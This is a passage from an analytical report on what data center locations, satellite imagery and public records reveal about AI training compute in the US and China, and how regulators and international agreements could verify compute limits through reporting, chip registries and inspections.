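The agreement may be partly luck. Abilene had more buildings by the time OpenAI released Astra in September, and the dates of the run aren't public. If OpenAI trained Astra after the third and fourth buildings opened, it may have used only about half of the site. The site's capacity quadrupled between March and November, so an observer needs to know the capacity at the time of the run, and even that is only an upper limit for a run at that site.

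A site's size is a better guide to a training run for some developers than for others. It works well for a developer that uses the whole site, needs nearly all of it for one run and has no comparable site nearby or on a fast connection. Anthropic fits this description less well. Epoch AI put the New Carlisle campus at 818,000 H100e in October 2026, enough for about 4.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Anthropic's largest run there would have been much smaller if most of the chips were serving customers, but it could have been larger if Anthropic had combined New Carlisle with other campuses. The size of Colossus 2 is a poor guide to any one SpaceXAI run, because the company rents out chips and trains several models at once.

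Developers may also outgrow single sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Training compute doubled about every six months over the longer period that Sastry and colleagues studied. If both rates continued for two years, training compute would grow 16-fold and the largest site about 11-fold. Developers could make up the difference for a while with longer runs or better utilization, but connecting several campuses would become more attractive.

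The largest site is already almost useless as a guide to where a run of 10²⁶ operations took place. Abilene could perform that many in less than two days at 35% utilization, but a developer could also spread the run over three months in a building that no public database lists.

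## Sites outside the United States and developers who rent abroad

Much of what outsiders know about Abilene and the Colossus sites comes from air permits, utility notices and securities filings. Rules on publishing such documents vary widely around the world. Epoch AI warns that without these documents it is less able to predict how a data center will develop, especially before any building has gone up.

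Epoch AI's database of 96 sites still consists mostly of US data centers. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to get a more even spread, so a foreign site can be listed while a US site of the same size is missing. A country's number of entries is therefore a poor guide to its share of the world's computing capacity.

Recent images can also be scarce. Epoch AI has two high-resolution images of Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in northern China, the later one from December 2025.

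Data centers abroad may also look unfamiliar. Chinese operators often put substations indoors, which hides one of the three features analysts look for. The developer Envision cools all the servers at the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, in China's Inner Mongolia region, with a single water loop and no central chiller plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Epoch AI's cooling formulas start from visible units such as chillers, so an analyst studying Galaxy would first have to work out which equipment releases the heat.

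### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, has a large data center at Horinger, near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI studied it in a November 2026 report, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, and describes what images of the site showed in *Huawei Horinger*.

Workers began clearing land in three zones in October 2023, but only two of the zones later had enough cooling for AI chips. Unusually, satellite images also showed whether some of the equipment was running. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears. Epoch AI saw these smears on some of the cooling towers, and in March 2026 it saw water vapor above the towers of Building 1. Building 4 had towers by then but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count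 it as fully operational until May.

| Building | Start of operation | Main evidence | Site's total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | Finished building, moving fans | 42 MW |
| 4 | May 2026 | Finished building, moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW |
| 5 | August 2026 | Finished building, moving fans | 170 MW |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | Local government notice, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW |
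| 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | Pace of earlier buildings and of a similar one at Wuhu | 351 MW |

Moving fans show that a building is releasing heat, but not how many of its chips are working. They are still better evidence that the building is operating than a finished roof is. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but it took another 15 months to start operating.

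Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI's cooling model gave a capacity of 286 MW for the site's Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5. Two checks gave 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. The researchers concluded from Huawei's chip sales that the three operating buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

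These figures also depend on how full the buildings are. Epoch AI assumes that servers fill about 76% of the rack space, the reported rate for the wider Horinger New Area. The 216 MW it lists for the four buildings is 76% of 286 MW. But the rate is an average for an area with many operators, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier.

Epoch AI finds that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. How full the racks are is uncertain, but even if every rack were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e, or 9% of Colossus 2. Doubling the original estimate would bring it to only 14%.

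Horinger has 81,000 H100e of computing capacity on 170 MW, while the same power at Abilene's ratio would support about 210,000. Xataka takes this as evidence that China is short of chips rather than electricity. Epoch AI traces Huawei's shortage mainly to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. It expects Nvidia's lead in computing capacity per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

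These estimates of chip supply are a better guide to China's total than any one campus. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site in the database, in the same region as Horinger, with an estimated 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power, which could reach 700 MW in 2027. Horinger is useful mainly as a detailed example of what Huawei's chips can do with a given amount of power.

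The forecast for 2028 is less certain than the current estimate. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e when Building 6 opens. The forecast relies on a report that the building can hold 100,000 AI chips, the assumption that Huawei will install its Ascend 950DT, and the same 76% occupancy rate. Another report mentions up to 50 buildings under a second phase, but that plan is unconfirmed.

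Official Chinese figures provide a partial check, although their units are unclear. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the Horinger New Area has 62 data center projects at various stages and 146,000 petaflops of installed AI computing capacity (one petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second). If the officials were counting 8-bit operations, the whole area would have about 74,000 H100e, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. If they were counting 16-bit operations, which most AI chips perform half as fast, the total would be about 148,000 H100e, which fits Epoch AI's estimate better.

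### Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei

Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as at Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e. The compute estimate is lower because Epoch AI thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to sell in China under US export controls. An H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 15% as many as an H100, so the estimate implies roughly 210,000 H20s.

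If Zhangbei had Huawei's chips instead, in the same mix as at Horinger, it would have about 80,000 H100e. The evidence listed for Zhangbei is satellite images, the cooling model and chip efficiency, with no company disclosure. The chip type is easier to guess at Horinger because Huawei makes its own chips.

H100 equivalents may also understate what Zhangbei can do. They count only peak operations, but inference also depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Nvidia did not slow the H20's memory, which is slightly faster than an H100's. A site full of H20s is therefore more useful for serving customers than its 32,000 H100e suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a separate measure of inference capacity, introduced in November 2026, that accounts for memory and for communication between chips.

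In the December 2025 image, some chillers on two of the buildings had snow in their fan openings. Epoch AI inferred that those chillers were off and the others were on, since warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow.

Epoch AI names Alibaba as the owner and "likely" user of the chips. For Horinger, it names Huawei as the owner but does not name a user.

### Who uses the Chinese sites

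Huawei rents out much of its computing capacity, so its ownership of the Horinger chips reveals little about whose models they run. Its Ascend cloud service had 1,714 customers in 2025, according to Gizmochina (2025). ABC Color reports that, according to local officials, more than 80% of Horinger's computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 kilometers away. This suggests that many of the customers are in Beijing, but not who they are.

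VNET, a Chinese data center company, operates the larger campus in Ulanqab. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both the owner and the user of the chips, but labels both attributions "speculative". VNET has said that the campus is intended for large language models and handles work related to training. Most operators disclose less about the workload, but VNET's statement doesn't identify the developer.

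The Galaxy campus still has no named user, although SemiAnalysis visited in September and saw a working 5 MW hall, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware says Envision is building the campus for two unnamed internet companies. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports that Al Jazeera's open-source unit used satellite images to follow the site from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a set of huge buildings about 15 months later. Neither the visit nor the images settled the size of the first phase, which Tom's Hardware puts at 120 MW and Lebanon24 at nearly 200 MW. One figure may be IT power and the other total power.

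The chipmaker's identity can also be a misleading clue to who operates a data center or whose models run there. Alibaba supplied 10,000 of its own Zhenwu chips for a data center in Shaoguan, in southern China, but China Telecom owns and operates the facility, according to Capital Brief's *Alibaba and China Telecom launch 10,000-chip AI data centre using own chips*. In Ulanqab, Alibaba's cloud division uses its newest chips to run Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, TechNode (2026) reports. Alibaba's chips therefore can't all be attributed to its own Qwen models.

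DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is building its own data center in Inner Mongolia. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there for inference and does not currently plan to train models on them, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by TechNode. That many chips would equal nearly 80,000 H100s at the performance Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's Building 6. An observer who found a remote, gigawatt-scale campus belonging to DeepSeek might well have guessed that it was for training.

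### Renting chips in another country

All these developers probably use chips in their own country. But a developer needs only a contract and a network connection to use chips abroad, and Chinese companies have a strong reason to do so because US export controls limit the chips they can import.

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. A satellite image of the building could not have shown who was renting the servers or where the model would go.

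The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, in data centers leased from non-Chinese companies. The newspaper cited people with knowledge of the arrangements and did not link any particular model to a particular building. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips belonging to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for AI work in areas such as finance and drug discovery.

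US companies also use sites abroad, notably in the Persian Gulf. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. OpenAI said the site could provide computing to people within 2,000 miles, which suggests inference, though the chips could also train models. The partners expected to open the first 200 MW in 2026, but an announced date is weak evidence of a working site, as Khazna's project in Ajman showed.

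In November 2025, Microsoft said it had already installed the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE and was using them to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as well as its own. An American company therefore owns these chips in the UAE, and they run several American developers' models for customers who could be from anywhere.

The Southeast Asian cases are known from journalists' sources, and the Gulf cases from company announcements. Developers have little reason to publicize rentals that might attract political attention, so the list of known cases is probably incomplete.

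### Disputes about where Chinese models were trained

"DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", from December 2024, says the company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip made for the Chinese market, but doesn't say where they were. In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips and was seeking remote access to data centers there. The official gave no public evidence. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters, and Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

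In a second accusation, The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwell chips. According to the report, smugglers had installed the chips in data centers outside China, let inspectors check them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such smuggling "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation. If the report is right, an observer who had correctly identified one of the original data centers would have kept counting the chips there after they had been moved to China.

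Moonshot has faced a similar accusation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes claims that the company trained partly on restricted US chips in other countries, such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. The brief account identifies no data center and attributes the denial to the embassy rather than to Moonshot, so it provides too little evidence for a conclusion about any model. Kimi K3 runs on Alibaba's chips in Ulanqab, but that doesn't show where it was trained, because a developer can train a model in one country and serve it from another.

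People also dispute whether Chinese developers have trained on Chinese chips at all, which bears on whether a site like Horinger could have been involved. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Journalists have widely reported that DeepSeek has done so too, but the company hasn't said so in its technical reports. Hugging Face found no sign of what hardware was used for at least 40% of the top models it examined, and some of the disclosures it found were only in Chinese.

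SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that Western chips still handled most of the company's inference. Epoch AI attributes such difficulties partly to unstable and poorly documented software, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use its new Ascend chips only for inference, which is consistent with that expectation.

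Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* raises the question of whether this is technically plausible. The chips probably had enough raw capacity. If they matched the Ascend 910C, they could perform about 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 90 days at 35% utilization, enough to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens even if it uses every parameter for each one. Getting so many chips to work together reliably would be harder, and the number of chips doesn't show whether Meituan managed it.

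### What national totals measure

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares come mainly from customs records, so they count chips by the country they reach. Adding up data centers by location also measures where chips are, but with larger gaps where sites are small or hidden. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted cloud regions, which showed where chips were available but not who rented them.

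A country's total can depend on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. The chips in Indonesia count toward Indonesia's total by location and by owner, but toward China's by user while INF Tech rents them. Microsoft's chips in the UAE count toward the Emirati total by location, even though a US company controls them.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include the compute that Chinese companies use abroad. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, added up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and an estimate of access to Western cloud services, and reached about 2.7 million H100e. For comparison, 10% of the 20.2 million H100e that Epoch AI counted worldwide in March 2026 is about 2 million. The two estimates use different methods and may cover different dates, so the difference between them can't be treated as the amount that Chinese developers rent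 abroad.

A colleague of Zakaria's checked his total by estimating demand instead:

1. Inference in China would keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. At 55% utilization, that requires 431,000.
2. Training adds about 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000.
3. If only 20% of all the country's chips are working at a given moment, the total is about 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk notes that the authors didn't share their results until both had finished, but the close agreement could still be luck. The last step multiplies the result by five, based on a 20% figure that is a judgment. ChinaTalk considers 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million H100e.

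The assumption of low use has some support. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, estimated that GPUs in China's computing centers were busy less than 30% of the time on average, according to ABC Color. A national total can therefore overstate how much computing developers in the country do there, and it leaves out the computing they rent abroad.

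## What compute governance can and cannot rest on siting evidence

A government that regulates frontier AI has to base its rules on facts it can establish, such as the compute used to train a model, the developer's revenue or the country where a chip ended up. Siting evidence is what outsiders can learn from a data center's location, buildings and power supply. It helps establish some of these facts fairly well and others hardly at all.

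### The facts each rule depends on

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act covers models offered in the EU wherever they were trained, so knowing the data center's location isn't enough to determine whether the Act applies.

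California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training run. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI used Abilene only for the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.5, even a perfect record of the work at Abilene would understate the model's total.

SB 53 places further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A regulator can check revenue in company accounts without siting evidence, which could point to the wrong developer. For example, xAI built Colossus 1 for itself, but Anthropic now rents the whole site.

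US export controls depend on what a chip can do, where it goes and who receives it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists the criteria for a controlled chip as total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centers. An observer can't tell from outside whether the chips at a site like Zhangbei meet those criteria.

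Smuggled chips may also be in places that public surveys miss. An expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that the chips were probably going to private clusters, because a public cloud company that openly evaded export controls would put its business with Nvidia at risk.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for an international agreement, four of which give numerical limits. Those four would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. Two of them would also cap computing speed at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second, about 5,050 or 50,500 H100e.

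| Rule | Fact it depends on | What siting evidence supplies | What else a regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ operations | Compute spent on one model | A rough maximum for each known site | Which chips worked on the model, for how long and how efficiently |
| SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | Compute spent on one model, including later training | A rough maximum for each known site | The same records, for every site and stage of training |
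| SB 53, further duties | The developer's revenue | Almost nothing | Company accounts |
| Export controls | Chip type, destination and recipient | Large sites in a restricted country | Sales and customs records, or an inspection |
| Treaty limit on speed | Capacity of a set of chips | A direct but rough estimate | The type and number of chips |
| Treaty limit on training | Compute spent on one model, anywhere | Places to inspect | A full count of chips and records of their work |

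Siting evidence is best suited to checking a limit on computing speed, because observers already estimate capacity. If the limit were 50,500 H100e, an estimate of 200,000 would be good evidence of a violation, but an estimate of 60,000 would not, given the usual errors in estimating power and chip type.

Siting evidence is least useful for judging whether smaller developers exceed the training thresholds, because their runs could fit in an ordinary data center. Regulators would most need the evidence for these developers, since OpenAI can clearly exceed 10²⁶ operations at Abilene.

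### Reporting instead of inference

An outsider estimating a training run's compute has to guess the number of chips, their utilization and the length of the run, but the developer can find all three in its own records. The AI Act relies on the developer's records, requiring it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The developer's technical documentation must also cover the compute, training time and energy used.

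The United States briefly planned to collect information about the hardware itself. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the rule covered clusters in a single data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

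That capacity is about 50,500 H100s if they work on 8-bit numbers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so a cluster at the reporting threshold would have drawn about 66 MW. Satellite images can reveal many sites of that size, so public evidence could have helped check the reports. If a public database had listed a 200 MW AI campus that nobody had reported, officials would have known which company to contact. The reports would have given officials the owner's figure for computing power, which outsiders find hard to estimate.

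The order also directed the department to propose requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train certain large models. These reports would have identified the user and the workload, which are the two facts hardest to infer from a building.

In September 2024, the department proposed detailed rules for regular reports on models and clusters. It had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

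By December 2026 the federal government was preparing to collect more information about data centers, but mainly about their electricity use. On November 27 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) says the survey would have 1,400 respondents and that the agency wants data from individual facilities to replace estimates. The proposal is open for public comment until January 26, 2027.

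The survey would be a large improvement on the EIA's three pilot studies, which covered Texas, Washington, and the Northern Virginia and District of Columbia area. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the pilots were voluntary and each participating company had to report on only one of its data centers. In a letter to the EIA, the office argued that a 1974 law already lets the agency demand data from major energy users, and recommended that the agency publish the results. If the EIA publishes only totals, outside observers will learn little about any one site.

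The 1 MW threshold is low enough to be useful for AI policy. Scher and Thiergart suggest the same figure for a registry of data centers because it corresponds to roughly 1,000 H100s. A site that size would need about 167 days at 35% utilization to reach the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations, so a single site below the threshold could cross that limit only with a long training run.

Larger sites will appear in other records. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes three further measures:

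- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal under which utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. It includes PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States.
- Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to an existing EIA form.
- The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, has submitted a reliability standard for data centers of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more.

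Members of Congress have also proposed disclosure laws for data centers. Senator Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, introduced in July, would require operators to report electricity and water use and would deny AI data centers a tax break. The Lobby News describes a House bill, introduced in April, that would require developers to disclose information before they build an AI data center. The bill was in committee in the spring. According to Compute Law Blog, which is probably describing the same bill, developers would have to publish the location at least 180 days before taking any definitive step.

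If that bill became law, observers would no longer have to search a county for cleared land. But the disclosure would be due 180 days before construction, when a site may not have a tenant, so it might not name the eventual user.

The EU already collects information on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. Owners and operators report details including their names, the data center's municipality, its installed power and its energy use. The public database gives totals rather than figures for each site, and facilities that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

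EU officials therefore receive some reports about models and others about buildings, but neither kind of report has to link a model to a site. In the United States, SB 53 covers models, and the EIA collects data on electricity. The state data center laws and bills described earlier mostly concern secrecy agreements, power, water and land. None of these requirements would produce a list of who trained which model and where.

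A country can also impose such requirements more easily on data centers inside its borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a government may claim authority over computing abroad, but such rules are hard to enforce and other states may contest them. Their 2023 survey suggests that most governments would have few large cloud sites to regulate. The EU also has leverage because developers want to sell models there.

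### How small a site observers can find

Reporting rules work only if companies and countries comply, so a government may want to check for undeclared sites. A site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to miss if nobody had tried to hide it. It would draw 130 MW, as much as roughly 120,000 US homes and far above the 50 MW threshold of the new US register.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. The cooling equipment changes at around this size, and a 10 MW facility may fit into a 2,000-square-meter building but need an array of cooling towers or large chillers. An array would stand out beside such a small building, because only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

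The outdoor equipment at a 1,000 H100e facility may be air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 H100e facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

The 10 MW figure comes from one open-source project by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognize data centers in images. The software found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

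Finding every data center in a sample is also easier than searching a country, where false alarms matter. Suppose an agency screens a million large buildings, of which 1,000 are data centers above 10 MW. Software that finds all 1,000 but wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged building in eleven would be a data center. Clymer's result is therefore compatible with the Federation of American Scientists' doubts about finding sites from images alone.

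Utility records could reduce the number of candidates, because data centers draw power day and night while most commercial buildings use less at night. But telecom offices, large refrigerated buildings and some factories also have steady loads, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the EIA has identified 137 in the US with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government could block. The records would also leave out power from on-site turbines like those at Colossus 1.

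The table compares some proposed limits with the 10 MW figure, assuming a 90-day run at 35% utilization.

| Training limit | H100e needed | IT power with H100s | Large enough to find from images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 186 | 0.27 MW | Almost certainly not |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,860 | 2.7 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ operations | 18,600 | 27 MW | Probably, if the chips are in one place |
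| 10²⁷ operations | 186,000 | 270 MW | Very likely, if the chips are in one place |

A longer run would need fewer chips. A site with 10,000 H100e, about the smallest that Clymer's software could find, would take about 167 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Decentralized training makes the limits even harder to enforce, because a developer can divide a run among sites that are each too small to attract attention.

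Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. With the GB200s at Abilene, 100,000 H100e would need about 86 MW of IT power instead of 130 to 145 MW. If Google's fifth building at Omaha has the chips that Epoch AI projects for 2028, the same capacity would need about 20 MW. A detection limit of 10 MW would then correspond to about 50,000 H100e instead of 10,000.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt. Together, these rates would reduce the power needed for a given capability by a factor of 4.8 each year. A model that needed a 130 MW site would need 27 MW a year later and less than 6 MW after two years. The rates may not hold, but even much slower progress would eventually bring many models below the detection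 limit. A government that wanted to keep restricting the same capability would have to lower its compute threshold over time, and so look for smaller sites.

All of this assumes that nobody has deliberately hidden the site. When they allow for concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Scher and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about detecting large sites. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that facilities with more than 10,000 H100e have large footprints and visible electrical equipment, and that surveillance can reveal major discrepancies with a country's declarations. The two papers largely agree about sites that nobody has hidden. There is too little public evidence to estimate how often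 a determined government could conceal a site.

Chip records provide another way to estimate the most compute that could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, in which identified companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced, which is a generous upper limit. A million H100e could perform about 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, more than any of the proposed limits would allow.

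### Verifying an international agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programs, offers a precedent for using satellite images in this way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency routinely uses images to evaluate what states have told it and to plan inspections. An image that doesn't match a state's declaration gives inspectors a reason to visit.

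Proposals for AI agreements use images in much the same way. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring power consumption. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's reports of its AI work are accurate, that the reported work follows the rules, that known data centers aren't doing unreported work, and that no large collections of chips are missing from the reports. Satellite images can help only with the last task.

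| Method | Finding undeclared chips | Establishing what chips are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public documents | Useful for large sites that nobody has hidden | Very little |
| Power-grid analysis | Useful for large loads if the utility cooperates | May distinguish training from inference |
| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Can show that chips are missing, without locating them | Very little |
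| Inspections | Can confirm or rule out a suspected site | Can check equipment and records |
| Monitoring devices on or near chips | Little help with chips that have no device | Potentially detailed, but unproven |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Possible if someone knows and reveals it | Possible if someone knows and reveals it |

Baker and colleagues place satellite images, public information and inspections of suspected sites among 15 supplementary methods. They count a method as supplementary if it can't complete any of the four tasks or if a violator could clearly get around it. Such methods can still make others more effective. For example, hiding a site from satellites takes extra money and people, which creates more chances for a leak.

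Images may be most valuable while a data center is being built. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check that they match the declared design, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors do the same at data centers to look for hidden rooms. Large sites often take more than a year to build, so an image of cleared land could give inspectors time to arrange a visit before anyone installs the chips.

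#### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. They think a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws only about 6 MW. Monitoring every data center would also be inefficient, because as of 2024 at least 80% of the industry's electricity went to work other than AI. The supply of advanced chips is much easier to monitor, since fewer than 20 factories make them.

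Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, each owner would register its chips and their locations, and each sale would require an update. Inspectors would count the chips and could install cameras to check that none left the building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a registry in less than a year, but they assume political support comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, and they have little confidence in most of their estimates.

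A server at a known place might also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. If the signals travel at the speed of light in fiber, a reply within one millisecond would mean that the chip was at most 100 kilometers away. Each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Current chips may not protect their keys well enough to stop a government from extracting them.

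Chip tracking would reduce the need for satellite searches. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden capacity only when an agreement began. That search could still be difficult because millions of chips are already in use.

Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. A company has fewer ways to hide a site than a national government, and its own government can demand permits, utility records and access to the building.

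#### Accounting for the chips' work

Once inspectors have found a site, they need to know whether the operator used its chips for a prohibited training run. In one approach, compute accounting, the operator lists the work its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the unverified chip time has to be too short for a violation.

At a site with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the calculation would be:

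1. Over 90 days, the chips have 216 million chip-hours available.
2. At 35% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 40 million chip-hours.
3. Inspectors therefore need to account for more than 176 million chip-hours, or about 81% of the total.

With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the site's computation. An estimate of the site's power made from outside, with a typical error of 40%, would be too imprecise to help. Inspectors would also need to cover longer periods and other sites, because a developer could split a training run across time or locations.

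Inspectors could verify the operator's account by repeating a random sample of the listed work on computers that both sides trust. If 5% of the entries were false and repeating the work always exposed a false entry, checking 60 random entries would give inspectors about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. But neither governments nor companies have built suitable trusted facilities, and a country might worry that inspectors would copy its models.

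Baker and colleagues describe devices that could allow such checks without giving inspectors direct access to a company's models. Security features inside a chip could record the code it ran. Separate devices could instead record traffic between chips or measure their power use. A secure computer could then compare the records with the operator's account and return only limited information, such as whether the work complied with the rules.

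Such technology would provide the strongest evidence about workload, but Baker and colleagues warn that violators could probably get around it until researchers solve several security problems. If every chip needed its own, governments would also have to manufacture and install millions of external sensors.

Governments could much sooner use information from the people who work on AI. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited as contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. These counts exclude many of the people who built or maintained the data centers. A whistleblower could say both where a training run took place and which model it produced. It is much less certain that anyone would come forward, especially if a government chose a small, loyal team. Developers may also need fewer people as AI systems do more of the research.

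When chips are rented, inspectors may also not know whether to blame the cloud company or its customer for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably detect. Inspectors could then treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity. This rule would help in cases like that of the Chinese company that rented servers in Malaysia.

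### Arguments about public tracking

Governments could keep all of this evidence confidential, but publishing it, as Epoch AI and other public trackers do, lets people who don't trust a company or a government check claims independently, often for the price of a few satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that state governments and civic groups use satellite images for checks like the count of xAI's turbines in Memphis, and that policymakers use them to follow construction in less transparent countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

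Critics worry that a mistaken estimate could become a false accusation. This is a reasonable concern, given mistakes like Epoch AI's first estimate for Fairwater. A published claim could affect a company's share price or its dealings with regulators before the company could respond.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence in stages. They could ask for clarification, investigate, then demand closer monitoring of the site, and later impose temporary shutdowns or partial penalties. Public trackers can't demand monitoring or shut anything down, but they can ask the company for clarification before publishing their evidence, and state how confident they are. This would prevent many false accusations as long as journalists and officials included the uncertainty when they repeated the claim.

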